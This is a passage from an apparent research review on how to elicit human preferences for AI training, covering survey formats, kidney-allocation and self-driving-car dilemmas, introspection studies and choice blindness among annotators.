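Age appears only in the shortest list, although it is one of the first things people think of. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 members of the public, almost all of whom brought up age without prompting. Most argued that younger patients would benefit more or that older ones were more likely to have complications. McElfresh and colleagues found that people tended to favour younger patients, but the patient descriptions omitted the years of life gained, so respondents may have cared about age itself or used it to estimate the benefit. The other designs give the benefit and omit age, so they cannot show whether people think the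 young should come first even when the benefit is equal. To find out, a researcher would have to list both and vary them independently.

The number of possible questions grows very quickly with the number of features. In Boerstler and colleagues' first study, four features with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible patients and 81 × 81 = 6,561 ways to pair them. They put the number of possible pairs in their second study at 5.76 million, but a respondent answered only 60 questions in a session. Researchers can estimate preferences from so few answers by assuming that each feature has a fixed weight.

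Half of the 20 interviewees did not treat features that way. Some considered only whether a patient had any dependents, and others ignored waiting time until it reached about five years. For someone who cares only whether there are dependents, the first one matters a great deal and the second adds nothing, so a single weight per dependent will be too low for the first and too high for the second. The researcher can detect this only by including at least three numbers of dependents, such as 0, 1 and 3, because a threshold and a steady increase look the same if every patient has either none or two.

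The range of values also affects how important a feature appears. The invented respondent from the first section gave 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.8 for each elderly dependent, so one dependent counts as much as eight years. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, however, life gained varies by up to 25 years and dependents by up to three, so the largest possible effects are almost equal (25 × 0.1 = 2.5 and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4). A researcher who reports that dependents "matter more" than years of life therefore has to specify how many dependents are being compared with how many years.

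The values also have to create real trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues drew most of their patients' features independently at random, which keeps two features from always changing together but can produce odd patients. They also designed six pairs by hand. In the easiest, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, while in the hardest, four favoured each. The interviewers instead asked each participant which features should count and then generated a pair in which two of those features conflicted, such as a patient with three dependents who had waited one year and a patient with no dependents who had waited seven. Each participant is then likely to face a real dilemma, but different participants answer different questions.

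### What respondents fill in

A short label can mean different things to different people. Keswani and colleagues therefore explained that "life years gained" is the number of years a transplant adds to a patient's life. A patient who would live 7 years without it and 15 with it gains 8. Without this explanation, some respondents might have thought the figure was the patient's total remaining years of life.

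Even when everyone understands a label, they may care about it for different reasons. Some interviewees took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some thought of the years of suffering on dialysis, and others believed that whoever had waited longest should go first. Suppose a patient has been on dialysis for seven years but joined the list only last year because a doctor referred him late. Someone who cares about suffering would give him high priority, but someone who cares about the queue would not. A system that had learned only a weight for "years on the list" would treat him as a newcomer whichever of these people it had learned from.

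Background information also affects answers. In the introduction, the interviewers told participants that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and several participants used this range to decide when waiting time should start to count. They might have chosen a different threshold if they had heard a different figure. A researcher who reuses the answers needs to keep the introduction as well as the questions.

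A question can reduce guessing by stating facts that respondents would otherwise infer. Several interviewees considered obesity relevant because they expected it to affect the operation, while others saw it as a matter of personal responsibility. The eight-feature design lists the chance of rejection separately, so respondents have less reason to infer medical risk from body weight. If they still penalise obesity, responsibility becomes a more likely explanation, though they may have other medical worries.

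But people may not use all of a longer description. Many interviewees simplified the comparison by ignoring features they considered irrelevant or differences they considered small. A shorter description also has a drawback, since six of the 20 were unsure of some of their judgements and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. A practical compromise is to begin with open questions about what matters, keep the features that people name most often, and then test whether adding another feature changes the weights of the others.

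### Choices, ratings and best–worst questions

The simplest format is the paired choice, such as "Which of these two patients should get the kidney?" It requires no numbers and little explanation, but the respondent has to read two descriptions for each answer. A single answer only ranks the two patients. With many answers about varied patients, a researcher can estimate how much of one feature makes up for a loss of another, and can use the Bradley–Terry model to convert choice frequencies into differences in utility.

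Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that these frequencies can be a poor guide to how much an improvement matters. Almost everyone will prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model assigns both improvements about the same value. In practice the problem is worse, because most datasets contain only one comparison of any two replies, so there is no frequency to observe.

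Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices between replies to the same prompt can always find the most preferred language model. In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, and another makes small improvements in style on two other prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three. But if correcting the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the first model is far better. The choices show which reply is better on each prompt, but not how much the prompts matter relative to each other.

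The proof allows choices to reveal the sizes of improvements if the options contain the trade-off that the system will have to make. For example, a researcher could ask, "Would you rather correct this medical error or make both of these improvements in style?" The answer is still a choice between two options, but it compares the size of the first improvement with the combined size of the other two.

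In a rating format, the respondent rates one outcome at a time, for example from 1 ("very bad") to 7 ("very good"). This is quick, so a researcher can cover many outcomes. However, the difference in value between a 3 and a 4 need not equal the difference between a 6 and a 7, and one person's 5 may be another's 7. As Whitfill and Slocum note, a five-star reply isn't five times as good as a one-star reply. It is usually safest to use ratings only to rank outcomes, with ties, within one person's answers.

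Best–worst choice falls between the two. The researcher shows several outcomes and asks which is best and which is worst. Suppose a respondent sees patients A, B, C and D and says that A has the strongest claim to a kidney and D the weakest. These two answers settle five of the six pairs, because A ranks above the other three and both B and C rank above D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. With three patients, the two answers give a complete ranking, and complete rankings can help separate groups with different preferences where paired choices cannot.

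The respondent has to keep more descriptions in mind, and the result is still only a ranking unless the researcher adds a statistical model. "Worst" also means only the worst in the set. If all four patients have a strong claim, the answer doesn't show that the one named worst has a strong claim too.

### Willingness to pay

Money provides a common unit for measuring how much better one outcome is than another. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one reply with a better one, and collected over 25,000 answers. They then trained a reward model to make the difference between two replies' scores match the stated amount as closely as possible. An improvement worth 5 dollars should therefore count as much as five improvements worth 1 dollar each.

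The labellers reported that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing. The amounts also seem to contain information that choices do not. On replies kept out of training, a model trained on the amounts predicted the labellers' amounts with an average squared error 56% smaller than that of a model trained on choices alone. The amounts therefore followed a pattern that a model could learn, but the test does not show that this pattern reflects what matters to the labellers, because it compared predictions with more amounts from the same people.

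The method also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person. A dollar is worth more to a poor labeller than to a rich one, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by how widely that person's amounts varied. This prevents the labeller who names the largest sums from dominating, but it also removes any real difference in how strongly people care. Nobody paid anything in the study, and people often name larger sums than they would pay, a problem discussed in a later section.

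Willingness to pay suits improvements to a chatbot better than the kidney survey. A respondent asked how much she would pay for Patient A to get the kidney instead of Patient B may refuse to answer or name a sum that reflects her income. She may also think money should have no part in the decision. A researcher who recorded her refusal as zero would conclude she did not care who got the kidney.

### Gambles and years of life

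Health economists have two question formats that measure the strength of a preference without using money. In both, respondents value a described state of health, such as constant back pain that makes it impossible to work, on a scale where full health is usually 1 and death is usually 0.

In the standard gamble, the respondent compares living in this state for certain with a treatment that gives her full health with probability p and otherwise kills her. The researcher varies p until she cannot choose. Each step is a paired choice, and if each one halves the remaining range, five choices narrow it from 100 percentage points to about three. Suppose she is indifferent when p is 80%. If she judges gambles by their expected utility, the value of the state is

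0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80

In the time trade-off, she compares ten years in this state with a shorter life in full health. Suppose she considers ten years with the pain as good as seven healthy years. If every year counts equally, ten years at utility u must equal seven years at utility 1, so

10 × u = 7 × 1, and u = 0.70

The same person has now given the same state two different values. She may have made a mistake, or she may have answered both questions carefully but not treated probabilities, or years, as the arithmetic requires.

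In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a formula for how people treat probabilities when they choose between gambles. People act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. A stated probability p gets the decision weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For gains, they estimated γ at 0.61. With p = 0.8, the numerator is 0.8^0.61, or about 0.873, and the denominator is (0.8^0.61 + 0.2^0.61)^(1/0.61), or about 1.437. The weight is therefore about 0.61, which matches γ only by coincidence. If she treats an 80% chance of full health as though it were about 61%, her indifference implies that the state is worth about 0.61 to her.

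The time trade-off also needs a correction if she cares less about distant years than about near ones. Suppose she discounts at 5% a year, so that each year's value is the previous year's divided by 1.05. The last three of ten years then hold less than three-tenths of the total value, and the state's value rises from 0.70 to about 0.75. After these corrections, the time trade-off gives a higher value than the gamble, reversing their original order.

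The choice of model matters if a system acts on the number. Suppose an operation has a 75% chance of full health and a 25% chance of death, so its expected utility is 0.75. A system that values the state at 0.80 would advise against it, but one that uses 0.70 or 0.61 would recommend it, even though she has said she would not accept any chance below 80%. Using the value of 0.61 corrects her treatment of probabilities if that is a bias, but ignores something she cares about if it is a reasonable fear of dying. Her answer to the gamble doesn't show which is true, so the researcher has to decide beforehand how people make mistakes. The exponent of 0.61 also comes from gambles over money and may not fit her.

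Both formats are demanding because the respondent has to imagine a state she may never have experienced and then weigh it against death or a shorter life. Some people refuse any risk of death, which would give even a minor complaint a value of 1, and some refuse to give up any years. A person who considers a state worse than death cannot express this in either question as described and needs a version that allows values below zero.

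### What a forced choice hides

All these formats can force an answer on someone who rejects the question. The best-known dispute about this concerns the Moral Machine, an online survey in which visitors saw drawings of unavoidable accidents involving self-driving cars and chose which of two groups the car should kill. Its dataset contains 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people, according to *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025). Visitors tended to favour saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people of high social status and, more weakly, women and physically fit people.

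Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the question format produced some of these preferences, because respondents could not say that the car should ignore a feature. They asked people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with one question for each feature. About half, chosen at random, had to favour one group or the other. The rest could also answer that the car should treat the two groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose favoured saving women, while 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

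These two percentages can be reconciled because gender was the only difference between the groups in the forced version, so even a slight preference for saving women was enough to determine the answer. The 87.7% shows which way people lean, but almost nothing about how strongly. Gender had only a small effect in the Moral Machine itself, where it competed with other features.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) defended the original survey in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They pointed out that its accidents differed in at least two respects, so someone who thought age should not count could decide based on something else. If millions had done so, age would have had no effect on the results. They agreed, however, that respondents could not directly say that age should not count.

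Awad and colleagues also criticised the wording of the third option. The first two options in Bigman and Gray's question mention killing children or elderly people, while the third says only that the car should treat their lives equally. It could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this problem in a second study, where the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Support for ignoring gender remained at 92.6%, but Awad and colleagues calculated that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. A slight majority now wanted the car to favour people who obey the law.

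Awad and colleagues then reported previously unpublished answers from the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, users could open a page with a slider for each feature and set it anywhere between the two groups, including the middle. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the answers matched the forced choices for most features. The preferences for saving humans, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians who crossed legally remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common position was the middle, which matched the weak effects in the choices. The only clear difference was for social status, where people's choices favoured high-status characters but their most common slider answer was equality.

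The slider results do not fully answer the criticism. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's forced choices, which may have pulled the final answer towards those choices. The users had also just answered 13 questions about whom to kill. The two methods still gave different results on age. About 80% of respondents in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted equal treatment, whereas slider users clearly favoured the young. But both sides found that people reject discrimination by social status when the question lets them say so, and a system trained only on the forced choices would have learned to discriminate by status.

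Bigman and Gray's third study had the same kind of limitation. They asked people to choose between a car whose decisions depend only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, and one whose decisions also depend on personal features such as age, gender and status. Almost 90% chose the first car. Someone who wanted to save children first but opposed discrimination by status had no suitable option, and would probably have chosen the first car.

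Paulo and colleagues describe a car that will hit a woman if it continues and a man if it swerves. Even the instruction "treat them equally" does not specify what the car should do. It could choose at random, alternate between continuing and swerving from one accident to the next, or always stay on course. Each rule ignores gender, but only the random choice gives the two people the same chance of survival. The rules also conflict in other cases. If one course kills three people and the other kills one, a random choice gives all four the same risk.

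Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced "equal treatment" with specific rules and asked people to rate them in dilemmas about age, status and gender. People mainly wanted the car to ignore personal features, and they found staying on course the most attractive rule, ahead of choosing at random. A developer who took "equal treatment" to mean a lottery would probably have disappointed many of them.

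### Equal, unknown or incomparable

People want more options than A and B in the kidney survey, too. *Who Gets the Kidney? (2025)*, which compares the choices of people and language models, describes hesitation and disagreement as pervasive in earlier studies of these dilemmas. McElfresh and colleagues showed 122 people 15 pairs of patients. One group had to choose a patient from each pair, while the other could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 30% of its answers.

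Researchers commonly treat such an answer as a tie. They then either discard it or give half a vote to each patient, and neither method reproduced the forced answers:

| | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Group that had to choose | 83% |
| Group with a coin, coin answers discarded | 89% |
| Group with a coin, coin answers split in half | 77% |

If the people who had to choose and those who could flip a coin were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin answers would have to go to the more popular patient to match the forced result. This means that many people who chose the coin probably favored one patient but did not think their preference should decide who got a kidney. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly chose the patient who drank less when they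 had to pick one, but most flipped a coin when they could. A system trained on the forced answers would always count the extra weekly drink against a patient.

In a second study, they compared several explanations of why people choose the coin. The simplest is that the patients seem too similar. If d is the difference between the patients' utilities and λ is the appeal of not choosing, this model gives

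P(coin) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^(−d))

With λ = 1, the chance that a person flips the coin is 58% when the patients are equal and 27% when they differ by 2. In other models, people flip the coin when both patients seem very deserving, when neither does, or when neither is better in every respect.

No single model fitted everyone best. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the similarity model fitted best for 29 and the model with two deserving patients for 22. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip the coin, fitted best for 30. The model based on conflicting features was best for nobody, but this version was extreme because it required one patient to be better on every feature, and the researchers fitted each person's model to only 20 answers. The results are good evidence that people flip coins for different reasons, but not enough to identify a particular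 person's reason.

A coin button is a poor substitute for asking the respondent what she means, because she might mean at least three different things. A system should respond differently to each.

A respondent who says "They are equal" is making a definite judgement that the two utilities are the same, or nearly so, and that the system may choose either patient. We can test this judgement by supposing that Patient A would live one year longer. If the respondent values that extra year, she should now choose A.

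An answer of "I don't know" gives no information about the respondent's utilities. She may lack a fact, such as how old the dependents are, or she may not have thought about the question before. The system should treat the answer as missing and find out why she gave it. The researcher can supply the fact she lacks, and if the respondent needs time to think, a later question or an interview with a person or a language model may help.

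When a respondent says "I can't compare them", she means that she understands the case but finds that neither patient ranks above the other or equal to them. Giving Patient A an extra year would often not change this answer. If the system records the answer as a tie both times, it has A equal to B and the improved A also equal to B. This implies that the improved A equals the original A, which contradicts her clear preference for the improved A. If the system leaves the comparison open instead, it can still learn that the extra year is an improvement, and it can refer the choice between A and B to a person or a rule that people have agreed on.

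None of these answers covers someone who thinks a feature should never count. A person who wants a car to ignore gender may still be able to compare the man and the woman, and may even slightly prefer one. Her answer is about the rule the car should follow, so the natural way to record it is to set the weight of gender to zero in every case. A researcher can ask separately whether a feature should ever count, before showing any pairs.

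Letting respondents answer "I don't know" or "equal" can lose information about their preferences. A respondent in a hurry can choose "I don't know" repeatedly, and someone with a slight but real preference may choose "equal". A follow-up question such as "If you had to lean one way, which would it be?" can recover some of this information. The researcher should store the lean separately from the first answer, so that a system can use it to predict what people would choose under pressure without treating it as what they think should happen.

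### Matching formats to purposes

One survey can use several formats, but people may rank outcomes differently when they choose between them than when they give numbers, as a later section describes. The table is for researchers who have already decided what they want to learn from the answers.

| Purpose | Suitable format | Scale | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out which of two outcomes someone ranks higher | Paired choice, with separate answers for "equal", "don't know" and "can't compare" | Order | People use the extra answers to save effort |
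| Estimate how features trade off against each other | Many paired choices with varied features | Relative weights, if the model fits | Thresholds and ignored features distort the weights |
| Rank a longer list of outcomes | Best–worst choice among three to five | Order, or size with a model | The answers depend on which outcomes appear together |
| Screen many outcomes quickly | Rating | Order within one person's answers | People use the numbers differently |
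| Compare the importance of improvements in different tasks | Willingness to pay | Size, in money | Income, refusal and inflated amounts |
| Guide decisions that involve a risk of death | Standard gamble | Size, from death (0) to full health (1) | The value depends on how people treat probabilities |
| Compare long-lasting states of health | Time trade-off | Size, from death (0) to full health (1) | The value depends on how people treat future years |
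| Decide whether a feature should count at all | Direct question about the rule, with its consequences spelled out | None | Attractive wording wins support |

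## Asking people for their reasons and priorities

Respondents can judge only a tiny share of the possible pairs of patients, and asking them what matters to them would be much quicker. Suppose a researcher asks the invented respondent from the first section to divide 100 points among the patients' features according to how much each affects her choices. Her weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.8 for each elderly dependent and 0.1 for each year of waiting. In Boerstler and colleagues' second kidney study, these features vary by up to 25 years, three dependents and six years, so they can change a patient's utility by up to 2.5, 2.4 and 0.6. These add up to 5.5, so if she knows her own weights, she should give the features 45, 44 and 11 points.

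The researcher can then divide the points by the ranges to get 1.8 points for each year of life and about 14.7 for each dependent, so one dependent is again worth about eight years. Three numbers now predict which patient she would favour in any pair, but not how reliably she would choose that patient.

This works only if she knows which ranges the researcher has in mind. If no patient had more than one dependent, the same weights would give 64, 21 and 15 points. A researcher who asks only "How important are dependents to you?" cannot turn the answer into a trade-off. The method also assumes that she knows what drives her choices, and psychologists have disputed for half a century whether people do.

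### The case against introspection

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known experiment, participants chose among four identical pairs of stockings. According to Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and instead people described differences between the stockings.

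Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by looking for a plausible cause. A difference in quality is a more plausible reason for choosing stockings than their being on the right. They expected reports to be accurate when the real influence is easy to notice and seems a likely cause. Even then, they thought, people are applying a theory that happens to be correct rather than observing their own thinking.

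They also drew on earlier experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before electric shocks but not when pictures of snakes appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not heartbeats, but they did not report being less afraid of snakes.

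In another of these experiments, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions, and the writers' opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the writers reported their new opinions. A respondent who says "I've always thought so" may therefore be sincere but wrong about having held the preference before being asked.

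Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for. People can report what they are attending to, and can often remember it shortly afterwards. If they are asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer the answer, and Ericsson and Simon attributed the inaccurate reports in earlier research to such questions. Someone who says "two dependents, but the other one has waited seven years" while comparing two patients is reporting what is on her mind. If a researcher later asks why she chose the first patient, she may have to work out an explanation.

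General questions are harder still to answer. Someone who has judged 60 pairs and is asked how she made her decisions has to put together an answer from the few pairs she remembers, and after many similar decisions she may be choosing with little conscious thought. Thinking aloud during the task should not change how people decide as long as they report only what they are already attending to, but asking them for reasons can direct their attention to things they would have ignored.

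Ericsson and Simon also suggested that a person who says she broke a problem into smaller goals has given little evidence that she did. If she can describe the goals, and they fit the problem and the rest of her behaviour, she probably remembers using them. In the kidney survey, "I tried to be fair" is similarly weak evidence, because it is compatible with almost any set of choices. "I ignored waiting time unless someone had waited over five years" can be checked, because it predicts particular choices.

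The dispute about the stockings continues. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to cover. For example, a person could correctly report that the right-hand pair seemed softer to her without knowing that its position made it seem so.

### Reported weights for homes and films

In 2025, Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested whether people can report how much weight they gave each attribute in choices they had just made (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*). Of the 1,144 people in their five studies, all in the United States, 723 made choices and 421 observed someone else's choices. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, described in a table of nine attributes. Two studies used hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and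 nearby traffic. The third used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The instructions told choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it.

Afterwards participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. Because not everyone uses graded weights, the researchers also asked them to tick the attributes they had cared about at all and name the one they had used most. The researchers then fitted several models to each person's choices. One was a weighted sum like the one used for kidney patients. Others included simplifications, such as considering a single attribute, counting all relevant attributes equally, or considering which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. The full weighted sum fit best for only 40% of participants. Earlier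 researchers had assumed that everyone used it, so they may have underestimated how much people know about their own choices.

Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between each person's nine reported weights and nine fitted weights. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the two sets lie on a straight line. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The team described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. None predicted more than 0.80.

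Reported weights can correlate highly with fitted weights and still get the trade-offs wrong. Suppose a person's fitted weights for three attributes are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and she reports 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The correlation is exactly 1, but she claims to care about an attribute that she ignored, and her reported weights make the first attribute about 1.3 times as important as the second when it is really twice as important. The participants' reports were mostly more accurate than this. On a scale from −1 to 1, they differed from the fitted weights by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

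People who used only one attribute could get a perfect correlation by naming it. They made up about half of the participants in the home studies and 15% in the film study. Without them, the average correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Knowing which attributes they ignored could also inflate people's correlations, so the researchers repeated the calculation with only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes. The averages were then 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, but 0.42 for films.

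Participants might have inferred their weights from memories of their choices, as an outsider could. To test this, the researchers showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid observers more for describing that person's weights more accurately. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers', even though the choosers had no such bonus. This is evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's view that accurate reports come only from theories about what plausibly influences people, since observers have much the same theories.

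The choosers may still have relied on private knowledge, such as a memory of having hated a small kitchen. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate than others, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser demographically.

These results are consistent with the stockings experiment, because the table listed nearly everything that could sensibly matter, and every attribute was a plausible reason. Participants didn't have to notice an influence like position, because the researchers randomised which option appeared on which side and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. A kidney survey also lists its features in a table, so people can probably report fairly well how much each feature matters to them. They may do worse on a feature such as body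 weight because, as Morris and colleagues point out, people may avoid noticing their social biases or prefer not to admit them.

People knew less about how they combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which simplifications they had and had not used, compared with about 17% by chance. For example, a respondent could be right that dependents matter most to her but wrong about whether she counts them or only checks which patient has more.

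### Can reported weights replace choices?

In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) tested how well the weights people report giving to attributes predict their new choices. In the first study, 239 people chose from 14 sets of three hypothetical homes, each described by six attributes, and then divided 100 points among the attributes. One or two days later they did the same with different homes. Random guessing would correctly predict a third of the choices.

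| Source of the weights | Choices predicted in the same session | Choices predicted in the other session |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the person's choices | 93% | 83% |
| Reported by the person | 83% | 81% |

The fitted weights have an unfair advantage in the first column because the researchers derived them from the choices being predicted. On new choices, they were only about two percentage points better than the six weights participants reported. The reported weights were also more stable between sessions, with an average correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.47 for the fitted weights. But they are not necessarily more accurate, since a person can repeat the same mistaken description of herself.

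This is the best evidence here that asking for priorities can reduce the number of questions needed. However, the participants reported their weights after making 14 choices, and they may have learned what they cared about by making them. The predictions also relied on those choices to determine how each person ranked the levels of an attribute. In a kidney survey, a researcher can assume that more years of life are better, but some respondents may favour a patient who will work long hours and others one who won't. Without those choices, the researcher would have to ask about the direction of each preference as well as its importance.

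### Stated priorities and ratings of AI responses

A developer who wants to adapt an AI system to a new user has to ask for priorities before the user has rated any responses. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied this situation using PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. The 1,396 people in their analysis had first used sliders to show how important it was to them that an AI system's responses be, for example, factual, safe or creative. They then had about six conversations each. Up to four language models answered the first message in each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 29,347 responses from 21 models.

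If the sliders reflect what people reward, someone who puts factuality first should give especially high ratings to factual responses. When the researchers tested this, the result depended on how they measured each quality. They first used the text itself, counting numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative" and cautionary phrases for "safe". Averaged over seven qualities, people who gave a quality higher priority did not detectably reward responses that scored high on its text measure more than other people did.

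The researchers then measured each model's qualities by other participants' opinions of how factual, safe or creative its responses were. On this measure, people did give higher ratings to models that were strong on the qualities they prioritised. The relation disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with a different quality, so it is not just that some people are more sensitive to good models in general. But the effect was modest. A person whose priority for a quality was one standard deviation above another's rewarded that quality by less than one rating point more, on average.

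The failure of the text measures doesn't show that people don't know their priorities, because the measures themselves may have been poor. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual people found a response, although they did find longer responses more factual. The opinions of other participants, however, describe a model's responses only on average. They can show that someone who values creativity tends to like models that others find creative, but not which features of a particular response she will reward.

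Length had the strongest association with ratings of any text feature the researchers measured. Among responses to the same message, those one standard deviation longer were rated about 5.6 points higher, after controlling for other features and the model that wrote the response. No slider covered length, but participants could comment on each conversation in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Participants' relative priorities on the sliders added no detectable information about how much weight they gave to length.

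The finding about length is promising but preliminary. Chen and colleagues added the analysis after writing their plan. Their rules for finding requests missed about four in five of them, and about a quarter of the comments they flagged were not requests. People also set the sliders before seeing any responses but commented after seeing some, so the comments may have been more useful because of when people made them as well as because they were concrete. Asking new users directly how long they want answers to be would help separate these explanations.

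Participants also rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favourite response. The reasons they gave closely matched their judgements of the response's qualities but had very little relation to the text's measured features. Someone may say truthfully that she chose a response because it was informative, without realising that its length made it seem so. However, participants gave their reasons and judgements at the same time, and may have made the two agree.

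None of this information helped much in predicting an individual's ratings. A model that ignored individual differences correctly predicted which of two responses a participant would rate higher in 65.8% of cases. Adding comments from the participant's other conversations improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from any kind of personal information. The sliders produced no detectable improvement. A better general model with no personal information improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

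Observing people worked no better than asking them for their priorities, since weights estimated from a participant's ratings in other conversations did not improve the predictions either. Chen and colleagues simulated participants with lasting differences of about the size they had estimated. When they estimated each simulated person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the correlation between the estimates was at most 0.044. About six conversations are therefore too few to learn someone's weights this way, even if the weights are stable. The next section returns to PRISM participants whom researchers questioned again two years later.

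### Choice blindness

People may give reasons for a choice they did not make. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of faces, then sometimes secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident explanations for choices they had not made. Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness.

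Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of task that developers use to train language models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, this was the response they had rejected. The page did not include the other response or any label that would help identify the one they had chosen.

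Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, which left 91% undetected. One participant had chosen a response that mentioned the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed a different response that wrongly claimed Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for giving specific and accurate information.

People who will defend either response may still have preferred one of them. The experiment measured whether they objected to a swap, and a person with a preference may have several reasons not to object.

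One possible explanation for missing the swap is weak memory. The participants had read two short texts by an unknown author and then saw one of them on its own. To notice the swap, they had to remember which text they had chosen, and someone can judge two texts carefully without remembering their wording. Some participants who did not object to the swap still gave justifications that matched their original choice, so they had apparently retained something of their first judgement.

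The texts were also unfamiliar. Wu reports that participants in studies of moral attitudes, who presumably had views before the experiment, noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. This fits the idea that people recognise their own answers more easily on subjects they have thought about, but the studies also differed in other ways.

Some of the pairs were probably close, because Wu required only that the two responses differ by more than a tenth of their text, measured in single-character edits. Participants agreed with the pairs' existing labels just 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This suggests that many preferences were weak or many answers careless, and it is better evidence of that than the undetected swaps are. But the existing labels are not a reliable standard, because the researchers who created the dataset agreed with their own annotators only 63%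 of the time.

Finally, some people noticed and said nothing. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote, in a box meant for a justification, that the response was not the one they had chosen. Criticising the response was not enough. Of the 50 participants, 20 (40%) showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven objected at least once, and nine described the manipulation only in a questionnaire afterwards, which may have prompted some of them to guess. Even so, the 91% figure does not measure how often people were unaware that anything was wrong.

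Wu replies that it doesn't matter to a developer why an annotator stays silent, because an unreported error leaves the same wrong label in the data whether or not the annotator noticed it. That is true if something has reversed the label, but in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses. The annotator's first choice goes into the data, and it isn't wrong just because the annotator later fails to recognise it.

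To find out whether a participant had a preference, a researcher could show the same two responses side by side again after the swap. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Why the participant did not object | Likely choice the second time |
|---|---|
| Preferred the first response but forgot which one it was | The original choice |
| Noticed the swap but did not mention it | The original choice |
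| Found the responses almost equally good, or chose at random | Either one |
| Accepted the swapped response as their own preference | The swapped response |

The last row is a real possibility. Wu cites experiments in which swapped choices between faces influenced later choices, and others in which secretly reversed political answers shifted people's voting intentions. A researcher therefore needs to repeat some pairs that were never swapped, to see how often people change their answers anyway. Including pairs in which one response is clearly better would help distinguish people with weak preferences from people who choose at random.

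### Which reports a learner can use

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they asked people for different kinds of report. Morris and colleagues asked how much people had used attributes that were in front of them during every choice. Nisbett and Wilson's participants could have explained their choices correctly only by naming an influence they had no reason to consider. Wu's participants had to recognise one of two texts. Someone could easily succeed at the first task and fail at the other two. Researchers should therefore vary position and wording to control for their effects, which respondents are unlikely to report.

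Concrete questions also help. In the studies of homes, people reported on attributes with definite levels, such as size. The PRISM sliders covered qualities such as factuality, which people can judge by very different features. PRISM participants' comments about length were more informative about how they would treat length. These comparisons don't prove that concreteness made the difference, because the people who reported on homes and those who commented on length had already seen examples.

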